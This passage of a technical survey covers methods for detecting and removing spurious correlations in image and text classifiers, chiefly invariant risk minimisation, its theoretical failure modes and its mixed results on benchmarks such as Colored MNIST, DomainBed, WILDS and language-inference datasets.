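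CoBalT trains a new classifier without testing concepts for instability. It samples each training image by picking a concept at random, then a class, then an image. Within a concept, the probability of picking a class is proportional to (1/n)^λ, where n is the number of images of that class with the concept and λ is 1 or 2. If a concept occurs in 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, λ = 1 picks a dog 90% of the time. This reverses the correlation within that concept, whereas sampling the classes equally would only remove it. The overall effect is milder because images belong to several concepts.

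Without group labels, CoBalT reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.0% or 90.6% on Waterbirds, depending on the rule for stopping training. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are misleading, it reached 80.0%, compared with 76.9% for a strong competing method. It works less well when concepts do not occupy separate regions of the image, as with gender in a face, and it does not produce a list of suspected spurious concepts.

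Other methods use image generators to make the missing combinations directly. Li and colleagues take training images that an ERM model misclassifies, find the region responsible for the wrong answer, and have Stable Diffusion keep that region and repaint the rest to fit the true label. If the model mistook a dog on a bed for a cat, this produces more pictures of dogs on beds. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, teach a generator a new word for the features that belong to the class, and use an ERM model to discard unsuitable pictures. Luo and colleagues cluster the images of each class, as DISC does, generate more images like those in the rare clusters, and then retrain the final layer on a balanced set of generated images.

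| Method | Named concepts | MetaShift, worst group | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISC (2023) | Yes | 73.5% | 88.7% |
| CoBalT (2024) | No | not reported | 90.6% |
| Li and colleagues (2024), with JTT | No | 78.4% | 88.3% |
| Luo and colleagues (2026) | No | 79.1% | 89.5% |

On MetaShift, the newer methods are five or six points ahead of DISC, which is about the size of the sampling error on that test set. Luo and colleagues outperformed DISC only when they also retrained the final layer. Their generated training images alone gave 70.3%.

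Some recent work, like DISC, aims to tell people what the shortcut is. *S²COPE* (2026) uses a model that generates concept descriptions. For ISIC images, it produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" without prior information that coloured patches often accompany harmless lesions in that dataset. Adding a patch to images of melanomas that the classifier had recognised correctly made it misclassify 74.9% of them. Filtering out images with such patches and retraining reduced this to 59.9%, although the filtering used patch labels to choose which concepts to act on.

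Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, also look for concepts in a model's errors, but need neither environments nor a bank. They break the activations of image patches down into about ten concepts per class. Then they take the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, where DISC takes it with respect to the weights. If the activations feed straight into the final layer, this gradient is

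∇ₐ loss = Σ_c (p_c − y_c) ω_c

Moving the activations a short way against the gradient shows which concepts to add or remove to correct a mistake. A concept scores highly for a class if this step tends to add it to images of the class that the model missed and remove it from images that the model wrongly assigned to the class. Because the formula contains the weights ω_c, the score reflects what the model uses, which DISC's score does not reliably do.

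Suppressing the high-scoring concepts in a trained model raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts left it at 43.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, although none of the concepts matched gender closely. The method needs enough misclassified images, and because it doesn't compare environments, it cannot show whether a concept's relation to the label is stable. If a comparison of recorded environments finds that a concept is unstable, one could use this method to check whether the model relies on it.

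## Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a model whose internal representation should leave out unstable information. It uses the raw inputs, the labels and a record of which environment each example came from. Unlike a test of named concepts, it does not require a list such as "grass" and "body shape", and it gives no result for each concept. Finding out whether the representation leaves out grass therefore requires examining the model after training.

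IRM has the advantage that it can work on inputs in which the concepts are mixed together, as they are in pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues simulated a target with ten causes and ten effects, and in half of the set-ups they scrambled the variables so that no single input corresponded to any of them. IRM estimated the weights of causes and effects more accurately than ERM in every set-up. It also beat invariant causal prediction (ICP), which tended to reject most of the causes.

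### The constrained objective

IRM divides a predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns an input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. The combination is written w∘Φ, and its average loss in environment e is Rᵉ(w∘Φ). IRM solves the following problem:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w

subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

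The first line alone is ERM. The constraint means that retraining the classifier on any one environment, with the features fixed, would not improve on the shared classifier in that environment. A representation that keeps only body shape satisfies the constraint, but one that keeps only grass does not, because the chance of "cow" on grass differs between the two countries.

For squared error and cross-entropy, the best classifier is determined by the average label given the features. The constraint therefore amounts to

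E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = E[Yᵉ′ | Φ(Xᵉ′) = h]

for every two environments e and e′ and every feature value h that occurs in both. If a value occurs in only one environment, there is nothing to compare it with.

Arjovsky and colleagues considered two simpler objectives and rejected both. The first minimises the loss in the worst environment. They prove that, under standard conditions, its solution also solves ERM with different weights on the environments, so it would still rely on the symptom X₂ in the earlier example. The second requires the features to have the same distribution in every environment. That would exclude the cause X₁, whose variance differs between the two environments.

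### From the constraint to a penalty

The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate training problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues reach a practical version, IRMv1, in four steps:

1. Replace the constraint with a penalty on how far w is from the best classifier in each environment, multiplied by a weight λ.
2. Measure this by the slope of the loss at w, not by the distance between w and the best classifier. The distance misbehaves near the right answer. If Φ shrinks a spurious feature almost to zero, the best classifier multiplies it by an enormous number to compensate, and the distance jumps. The slope changes smoothly, and for a convex loss it is zero exactly when w is best.
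3. Fix w in advance. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking Φ and enlarging w, without changing any prediction. For linear classifiers, they prove that the single number 1.0 is a sufficient choice.
4. Square the slope, so that positive and negative slopes both count against the model.

The result is

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken with respect to w at w = 1.0

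Φ is now the whole network, up to its final scores. Training never changes w, which serves only to measure whether multiplying all the scores by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the loss. When λ is zero, IRMv1 is ERM. (EIIL uses the same gradient to infer environments.)

In practice, the slope is estimated from a small batch of examples. This estimate is noisy, so its square is positive on average even if the true slope is zero. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore multiply the slopes from two separate batches from the same environment, which on average gives the square of the true slope.

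### What the penalty measures for grass and for shape

Let the label be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let the loss be half the squared error. Suppose a predictor f outputs a when there is grass and −a when there is none. As Kamath and colleagues work out for this loss, the slope is

E[(f(X) − Y)·f(X)] = a² − ar

where r is the correlation between grass and the label. In the first country, r is 0.6. ERM with only grass to go on would choose a = 0.7, the average of the two countries' correlations, so the slope in the first country is 0.49 − 0.42 = 0.07. It is positive because the outputs are too large: the average label on grass is 0.6, but the predictor outputs 0.7. A predictor that uses shape in the same way has a = 0.5 and r = 0.5, so its slope is zero.

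| Predictor | Slope, first country | Slope, second country | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, a = 0.7 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.51 |
| Grass, a = 0.6 | 0 | −0.12 | 0.52 |
| Shape, a = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Always outputs 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The second row shows why one environment is not enough. A grass predictor tuned to the first country has no penalty there, and its fault appears only in the second country. The predictor in the last row ignores its input and also has no penalty, so only its high loss counts against it.

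The squared slopes are much smaller than the differences in loss, so λ has to be large. With λ = 1,000, the best combination of the two concepts still gives grass a weight of about 0.1, compared with 0.54 for shape. With λ = 10,000, the weight on grass falls to about 0.01. No finite λ brings it to zero, because near zero the benefit of using grass is proportional to its weight, while the penalty is proportional to the weight squared. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) analyse the general difference between penalties that eliminate a shortcut once they are strong enough and penalties that only shrink it at any finite strength.

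### Colored MNIST

The standard test of IRM is Colored MNIST, the digit experiment described at the start. The digit matches the label in 75% of images in every environment, because a quarter of the labels are wrong. Colour disagrees with the label in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The table adds the result for IRM to the earlier figures from Arjovsky and colleagues, which are averages over ten runs.

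| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

IRM lowered training accuracy by nearly 17 points and raised test accuracy by almost 50. The model was not fully invariant, because for scores near the extremes, where there were few examples, the same score still corresponded to different chances of a "1" in different environments. Its test accuracy was also six points below that of the model trained without colour.

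IRM reached 66.9% under favourable conditions. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's training settings, such as λ, partly by accuracy in the test environment, which a real user would not know. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with squared error and random settings, IRMv1 usually had a much lower test loss than ERM. But the network that did best on the training objective had a clearly higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs 0.

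Less data also reduces accuracy. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), with only 5,000 images per training environment, ERM reached 27.2% test accuracy and IRM did worse. The paper attributes IRM's result to enforcing the wrong kind of invariance, arguing that the label causes the colour. This is doubtful, because Arjovsky and colleagues note that the frequencies of digits and labels are the same in every Colored MNIST environment, so both kinds of invariance lead to the same answer. The small sample and the training settings are more likely causes, especially since the paper's own method, the best of those tested, reached only 45.2%, which is below chance.

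### Passing the penalty without being invariant

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling *all* the scores would help. Kamath and colleagues show that this is much weaker than the original constraint, using a version of Colored MNIST with one bit for the digit and one for the colour. The digit disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in every environment, while the colour disagrees in 20% of cases in one training environment and 25% in the other. The digit is both the stable cue and the stronger one, so the problem should be easy.

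A predictor that uses both bits nevertheless has zero slope in both environments. When digit and colour point to +1, it outputs 0.956. When the digit points to +1 and the colour to −1, it outputs 0.294. (With the signs reversed, the outputs are reversed too.)

| Case | Output | Average label, first environment | Average label, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour both +1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
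| Digit +1, colour −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The predictor is overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second, and the two errors cancel in each environment. The predictor would violate the original constraint, because the same output has a different average label in each environment. A similar cancellation kept the residual test from detecting the change in grass.

This predictor also has a lower training loss than the truly invariant one, so the linear form of IRM prefers it:

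| Predictor | Loss, first environment | Loss, second environment | Loss when colour disagrees 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Truly invariant | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear form of IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

On the shifted data, the linear form of IRM performs worse than ERM. As λ grows, IRMv1 moves smoothly from the ERM solution to the linear IRM solution and relies more on colour. Adding training environments does not help as long as colour disagrees with the label in less than 28% of cases in each environment.

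With squared error, such extra solutions exist only if the digit disagrees with the label in less than about 14.6% or more than about 85.4% of cases. The original Colored MNIST uses 25%, so the problem could not have shown up on the benchmark that made IRM famous. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on images with the lower noise level, IRMv1 did only about as well as ERM.

### Choosing the wrong invariant predictor

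Even if perfectly enforced, the original constraint does not guarantee the best predictor for new environments. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two cues, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1. In every environment, the average label given either cue alone is 0.3 times that cue's value. Both cues are therefore invariant, but no predictor that combines them is, so IRM can use only one of them.

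The first cue is 0, and thus uninformative, in a third of examples in every environment. The second is 0 more often in some environments than in others. If it is rarely 0 in training, IRM picks it because it has the lower loss. In a new environment where it is nearly always 0, the predictor is hardly better than a constant, while the first cue would have worked as well as before. Similarly, a cow's face could be equally reliable wherever it is visible, but less useful in countries where most photographs show the cow from behind.

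Sampling error causes a different failure. In a finite sample, the average label for a given value of a feature is never exactly equal in two environments, even if the feature is invariant. As mentioned earlier, errors of half a percentage point were enough to make a strict form of IRM ignore its input. IRMv1 tolerates such errors while λ is small. But when Kamath and colleagues raised λ on the slightly altered data, the solution at first followed the one for the exact data and then abruptly became the predictor that always outputs 0. So λ has to be large enough to remove the shortcut but small enough, given the sample, that the predictor still uses its input. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

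### A shortcut outside the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues study the nonlinear case, which is the relevant one for deep networks. They construct a predictor that is almost perfectly invariant on the training data but relies on spurious features for nearly all other inputs.

Rosenfeld and colleagues model the spurious features of each class in each environment as a cloud around a centre. In a space with many dimensions, almost all its points lie at about the same distance from the centre. They draw a ball with a slightly larger radius than this around each centre, so that the balls contain nearly all the training data. Their predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls, but outside them it uses all features, exactly as ERM would.

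The share of training examples outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8)

where d is the number of spurious dimensions and √ε is the radius of the balls relative to the typical distance from the centre. With d = 1,000 and ε = 1.5, the balls are about 22% larger than the clouds, and p is about one in 37 trillion. The penalty shrinks in proportion to p², up to factors that depend on d and on the positions of the centres. No realistic dataset would contain even one example on which this predictor differs from the ideal one.

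In a new environment whose centre is far enough from those of all the training environments, almost every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations are also reversed and strong enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

This proves that such predictors exist but doesn't show that training finds them. There is no obvious reason why gradient descent would produce a rule with such odd boundaries. But the result rules out any guarantee based on a low penalty alone, and Rosenfeld and colleagues extend it to several of IRM's successors. They add that the guarantee would return if the training environments covered the full range of possible conditions, but ERM could then be expected to do just as well.

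### Replies and repairs

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, defend the original IRM problem, but not IRMv1. They prove that the solution to the original problem has the lowest possible worst-case loss, without assuming linear relations or normal distributions. The main conditions are that every representation that is invariant in training is invariant in all environments, and that the training data cover all values of the stable features. The first condition rules out by assumption much of what Kamath et al. and Rosenfeld et al. worried about, and Toyota and Fukumizu say that nobody yet knows what would guarantee it in their setting.

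*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) changes the method by giving each environment its own classifier and using their average to make predictions. Training adjusts the classifiers in turn, each to reduce the loss in its own environment. When no such adjustment reduces the loss any further, the average is an invariant predictor. This also holds for many nonlinear classifiers, so the method avoids the restriction behind the linear form's failure.

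V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), penalises the variance of the loss across environments instead of the gradient. In the two countries, the grass predictor with a = 0.7 has losses of 0.325 and 0.185, while the shape predictor has a loss of 0.375 in both, so V-REx penalises only the grass predictor. But it can also penalise a sound predictor, whose loss may vary too. In the example with a cause and a symptom, the cause's mean squared error is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, only because the target is noisier in the second.

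Invariance helps little if the stable features determine the label completely. Suppose body shape always identified the animal correctly. A network could then give the right answer with near certainty even if its scores still depended partly on grass, and the penalty would be close to zero. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) proves that the invariance principle is insufficient in such cases. The paper adds an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation carries, to discourage the use of superfluous features. Its guarantee for classification also requires much stronger limits on how environments may differ than its guarantee for regression.

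In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya (2022) propose MRI, a "reciprocal twin" of IRM that compares the average output given the label across environments, rather than the average label given the output. Its practical version requires only that the average of output times label be the same in every environment. For the predictor that passed the linear form of IRM, this average is 0.698 in one environment and 0.665 in the other, so MRI rejects it. The method assumes that each label has the same frequency in every environment, which hospitals with different proportions of tumour patients would violate.

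Huh and Baidya also found that IRMv1's problems come partly from how people train it. With the usual penalty, it often collapsed to a constant output. Training it with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique that enforces constraints without an enormous λ, raised its test accuracy on Colored MNIST from 23% to 66%, about the same as MRI's. On a version with less label noise, accuracy was again similar (91% for IRMv1 and 90% for MRI), but IRMv1 had a much higher test loss (0.47 compared with 0.29). Its scores still depended on colour, though rarely by enough to change the answer, so accuracy alone can make a model look more invariant than it is.

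### Using IRM to look for unstable concepts

An analyst who has a list of concepts can use IRM to look for ones that may be spurious, although IRM does not itself name any concepts. The analyst trains one model by ERM and another by IRM on the same data, then compares how strongly the two models respond to each concept. If the ERM model responds strongly to "grass" and the IRM model responds weakly, the IRM penalty has probably suppressed that concept because its relation to the label changes across environments.

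The two models should differ only in their training objective. Grunenwald and colleagues' text experiments are a good template. They use the same frozen language model to turn each document into 768 numbers, and train only a linear layer on top, once with ERM and once with IRMv1. Because both layers take the same features as input, one concept activation vector works for both models, and the response to the concept is the product of that vector and the layer's weights. However, neither model can learn new features, so any concepts the frozen model has entangled will stay entangled.

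A comparison could go as follows:

1. Train both models on the same frozen features with several random seeds, and IRM with several values of λ.
2. For each concept, measure the change in the score when the concept changes and everything else stays the same, either with edited inputs or with the concept activation vector.
3. Divide by the spread of each model's scores, since a strong penalty can shrink all of them.
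4. Train IRM again after shuffling the environment labels within each class. Any drop in response that remains is a side effect of the penalty, not a sign of instability.
5. Treat a concept as a suspect if its response falls more with the real environments than with the shuffled ones, and follow up with a direct test.

The two-bit examples from Kamath and colleagues show that this can work well but can also badly mislead. The figures below are the changes in output when one bit flips, before any rescaling.

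| Data | Concept | Response, ERM | Response, linear form of IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit wrong in 25% of cases, colour in 10% and 20% | Digit | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| | Colour | 1.20 | 0 |
| Digit wrong in 10% of cases, colour in 20% and 25% | Digit | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| | Colour | 0.49 | 0.66 |

With the proportions of the original Colored MNIST, the comparison perfectly identifies colour as the spurious concept. In the second dataset, the response to colour rises and the response to the digit falls, so an analyst would wrongly suspect the digit. Comparing the environments directly would have given the right answer for both datasets, because colour's error rate varies between environments while the digit's stays constant.

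A concept that keeps its influence under IRM may still be unstable. It may not have varied across the training environments, λ may have been too small, or the errors may have cancelled out. The comparison also cannot reveal a shortcut that is missing from the analyst's list, even if IRM has suppressed it. If the IRM model does much better than the ERM model in a new environment but no listed concept explains the difference, the list is probably incomplete.

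A fall in response does not prove that a concept is spurious, either. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) uses a variant of Colored MNIST in which colour does affect the label, but by an amount that differs between environments. IRM therefore discourages a model from relying on colour, even though a model that took the environment into account could use it to predict better.

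## How invariance methods have performed on images and text

IRM has done well when researchers planted a shortcut in the data and gave it a different strength in each environment. On benchmarks of naturally collected data, it has usually done no better than ERM. These findings are compatible because suppressing unstable features helps only if a shortcut's strength varies across the training environments and relying on that shortcut lowers test accuracy.

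### DomainBed and WILDS

The best-known negative result is from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors. They built DomainBed, a common test for domain generalisation methods, which aim to predict well in environments absent from training. They ran nine algorithms on seven image datasets under the same conditions, and carefully implemented ERM was state of the art on all seven. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that most earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms.

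One inconsistency was in how researchers chose settings such as λ. DomainBed compares three selection rules: accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments, accuracy on a training environment left out of training, and accuracy on the test environment. A real user can apply only the first two. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete. IRM's original score on Colored MNIST depended partly on choosing settings by test-environment accuracy.

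*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets from real applications, such as finding tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, IRM and the other methods in the benchmark had no consistent advantage over ordinary training (ERM). The satellite images on which IRM trailed ERM in the Discover and Cure experiments come from WILDS.

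These benchmarks use recorded environments, which are normally the most trustworthy kind, but the environments may not differ in the way invariance methods require. PACS, one of the DomainBed datasets, uses photographs, paintings and cartoons for training and sketches for testing. Every style includes all seven kinds of object, so style is a weak predictor of the label. *OoD Bench* (2022) calls this a diversity shift, in which the new data look different, and distinguishes it from a correlation shift, in which a feature's relation to the label changes. IRM is designed for correlation shifts, but much of the earlier research used datasets dominated by diversity shifts. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* adds that the shifts in DomainBed are subtle and spread over many dimensions, while Waterbirds and the coloured digits each have one strong shortcut.

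*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) instead blames the training, arguing that minimising the error and a penalty together can raise the error and so hurt accuracy in both old and new environments. It proposes reducing the penalty only as far as it can go without raising the training error above its minimum. This can help when a network has many ways to fit the training data equally well, but it would not help with the cows and camels, where the lowest training error requires using the grass.

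### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts

The test environment matters as much as the training environments. Suppose we test the cow and camel classifiers in a third country where the grass rule is right 85% of the time. ERM, which follows the grass, scores 85%, and a perfectly invariant model that uses body shape scores 75%. The invariant model scores higher only if the grass rule is right less than 75% of the time, so a benchmark without such a country will favour ERM even though grass is spurious.

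Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most leading benchmarks have this fault. They point to a pattern called "accuracy on the line": across many models, those that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on the new data. If the new data made shortcuts harmful, models that gained accuracy by using them should do worse there. They derive conditions under which a shift in the data exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and prove that the pattern disappears under those conditions. Most of the datasets they audited still show the pattern. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation sharply. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes the same work and warns against averaging results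 over datasets, because the average can hide the few on which shortcuts matter.

Averaging over the examples within a dataset can also hide failures caused by spurious correlations. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. They then searched for subsets of the test examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower between the two accuracies.

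| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in four photo collections (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
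| Objects in four styles (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the whole test set and −0.60 for the subset. Searching for negative correlations might have turned some up by chance, but the researchers checked the subsets on models that were not used to select them. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty does not explain the result.

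This is good evidence that the benchmarks contain examples on which better models fail systematically, but weaker evidence that shortcuts are the reason. Wrong labels would have the same effect, since a better model disagrees with them more often. A minority of examples with a strong negative pattern could also outweigh many with no pattern, so the first row doesn't show that a shortcut does harm on 77% of X-rays. Patients with certain pleural conditions were more common in the X-ray subset (68%, compared with 61% overall), but most of the other datasets have no such records.

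Newer models are harder to judge. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models on the same subsets without further training and found positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00. They do not take this as a sign of robustness, because the models' training data may have included both kinds of data or neither. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) raises the first possibility for web-scale training data in general.

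### Language inference with known biases

In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (2021), Dranker, He and Belinkov tested IRM on natural language inference data that became more realistic step by step. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

The first experiment was a toy version in which each sentence was a single letter, plus an extra letter that agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. When the extra letter never agreed with the label in testing, ERM scored 0% and IRM scored 100%.

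The next experiment used real sentences and fine-tuned all the weights of BERT, a pretrained language model. A marker at the start of the hypothesis agreed with the label in 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other. When the marker was always wrong, ERM scored 79.2%, IRM 83.5%, and a model trained without markers 88.9%. IRM therefore closed less than half of the gap between ERM and the model trained without markers. The gap was also smaller than in the toy version, because the sentences predicted the label better than the marker did and ERM had only partly relied on the marker.

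The last step used biases already in the data. In one dataset, hypotheses containing words such as "not" are often labeled contradiction, and in another, sentence pairs that share many words are often labeled entailment. To build environments, Dranker and colleagues trained a model on only the biased feature and sorted examples by whether its confident predictions were right ("aligned") or wrong ("misaligned"). They then mixed the two kinds in ratios of 70:30 and 90:10.

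| Bias | Test examples | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the hypothesis (accuracy) | Misaligned | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| | Aligned | 97.4% | 91.4% |
| | Unbiased | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Shared words (F1 score) | Misaligned | 62.7% | 64.1% |
| | Aligned | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| | Unbiased | 85.2% | 83.8% |

IRM gained 2.5 and 1.5 points on the misaligned examples, but its results there had standard deviations of 2.3 and 3.9 points across runs. It had no advantage on two outside test sets. On one, where shared words are deliberately misleading, both methods got nearly all the non-entailed examples wrong.

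The way the environments were built may have hurt IRM's performance. Annotators disagreed more about the misaligned examples. Only three of five annotators chose the majority label for 31% of the misaligned examples, compared with 11% of the aligned ones. The environment with more misaligned examples therefore probably had noisier labels, which makes sound features look unstable too.

Dranker and colleagues also varied the data one factor at a time. IRM tended to beat ERM when the bias was strong, many examples contained it, and the training set was large. With less data, some IRM runs did little better than guessing. An analyst can detect this failure without data from a new environment, because training accuracy is just as poor.

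Every environment in this study was built around a known bias, so the study is not evidence about natural environments. Grunenwald and colleagues write that it found limited benefits, but they mistakenly describe it as using genres of text as natural environments.

### Three kinds of shortcut in three text datasets

Grunenwald and colleagues (2026) asked whether IRM's success depends on how a shortcut arises. They trained one linear layer on top of a frozen language model (DistilBERT), the set-up recommended earlier for comparing ERM with IRM. The three tasks were judging whether readers found a book review helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions.

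Spurious correlations were created in three ways. In the first, the label influenced which word, such as "moon" or "sun", was inserted before common words like "the" and "of" throughout the text. The inserted word agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word, and the word failed to match this variable 1% or 10% of the time. In the third, more examples were kept if they fitted a stereotype, such as long descriptions of romances and short descriptions of thrillers. All three correlations were reversed in the test data.

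The table gives accuracy on the reversed data, for ERM first and then IRM.

| Origin of shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Common cause | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

On test data unlike the training data, IRM beat ERM in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training data, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM because it gave up a useful predictor. The size of the gain depended mostly on how badly ERM did, since IRM's scores ranged only from 64% to 84% while ERM's ranged from 12% to 76%. Dranker and colleagues may have found such small gains with inserted markers because ERM still scored 79% there.

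The results for common causes are less secure than the others. In the preliminary runs for choosing λ, ERM beat IRM for this kind of shortcut at every noise level on all three datasets. On news topics, ERM scored 78% to 88% in those runs but 24.4% in the main results, and Grunenwald and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also chose λ by accuracy on the reversed data, which favours IRM. That choice matters less for the other two kinds of shortcut, because with 20% of labels flipped, IRM beat ERM by a wide margin at all four values of λ they tried.

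### Environment gaps and label noise

Grunenwald and colleagues tested how much the environments must differ by varying the gap in the shortcut's agreement with the label between two environments, while keeping the average agreement at 85%. With no gap, IRM behaved like ERM, as expected. IRM often started to discard the shortcut with only a small gap, and its accuracy on the reversed data tended to rise as the gap widened.

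They call this encouraging for real applications, where differences may be subtle, but their environments were large, with 40,000 book reviews in each. At that size, the standard error of the difference in agreement is about a quarter of a percentage point. It would be over two points with 500 examples in each environment, and a small gap could then easily be chance.

Flipping a growing share of the training labels before adding the shortcut weakened the link between text and label but left the shortcut as strong as before. For shortcuts produced by the label or by selection, raising the share of flipped labels from 0 to 25% cut ERM's accuracy on reversed data by 28 to 50 points. With the penalty weight λ at 100, IRM's accuracy changed by about seven points at most, and sometimes rose. With no flipped labels, though, ERM could do better. On news topics with a shortcut produced by the label,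 it scored 80.7%, compared with 73.3% for IRM.

*Understanding Domain Generalization* shows that several invariance methods resist label noise in theory, but its experiments on artificial and real datasets gave no clear evidence that this resistance improves performance in general.

### Gender in biographies and actors in film reviews

Two further experiments used more realistic shortcuts. In the first, a model classified short biographies from the Bias in Bios collection into two professions, one mostly male and one mostly female in the data. Names and pronouns reveal gender, so a model can use gender as a shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of the biographies in one training environment and 80% in the other. The test data contained only exceptions, such as male nurses and female physicians.

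Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from ERM's 43.35% to 78.78%. It helped more when the professions were similar (from 28.3% to 72.3%) than when they were very different (from 58.4% to 85.3%), because similar professions give the model fewer other clues. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM reached only 47.1%, which is slightly below chance but well above ERM's 8.4%.

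The link between gender and profession is real, but the experiment exaggerated it and flipped 25% of the training labels to make gender a more attractive clue. In a supplementary run with six professions from different fields, ERM alone scored 70.6% on reversed data, and only about a quarter of its answers followed the reversed gender clue.

The second experiment replaced an actor's name in 5% of the training film reviews, using Morgan Freeman's name mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly in negative ones. The name always matched the sentiment in one environment and did so 85% of the time in the other. The experiment measured sensitivity as the drop in accuracy when a misleading name appeared, averaged over positive and negative reviews.

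| Model | Accuracy, all test conditions | Drop, negative reviews | Drop, positive reviews | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.739 | 0.221 | 0.151 | 0.186 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 0.745 | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.146 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 0.726 | 0.124 | −0.001 | 0.061 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 0.704 | 0.148 | −0.051 | 0.049 |

The strongest penalty, with λ at 100, cuts measured sensitivity from 0.186 to 0.049 and lowers accuracy by 3.5 points. Part of the drop in sensitivity is an artefact of averaging, because a misleading name raised accuracy on positive reviews, which partly cancelled the fall on negative ones. If we ignore the signs, the average effect is about 0.10 with λ at 100 and 0.06 with λ at 75. The weaker penalty therefore reduces sensitivity more, and its accuracy is also higher.

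The accuracy figures combine reviews with no added name, a helpful name and a misleading name, so the cases in which the shortcut works raise ERM's score. On reviews with misleading names alone, IRM with λ at 100 reached 67.1% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for ERM. On the unaltered reviews, the penalty lowered IRM's accuracy to 71.6%, compared with 75.9% for ERM.

No single λ suited every task. Grunenwald and colleagues used 100 for the inserted words and 1,000 for the biographies, while 10 gave the highest overall accuracy on the film reviews.

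### Fine-tuned models and natural environments

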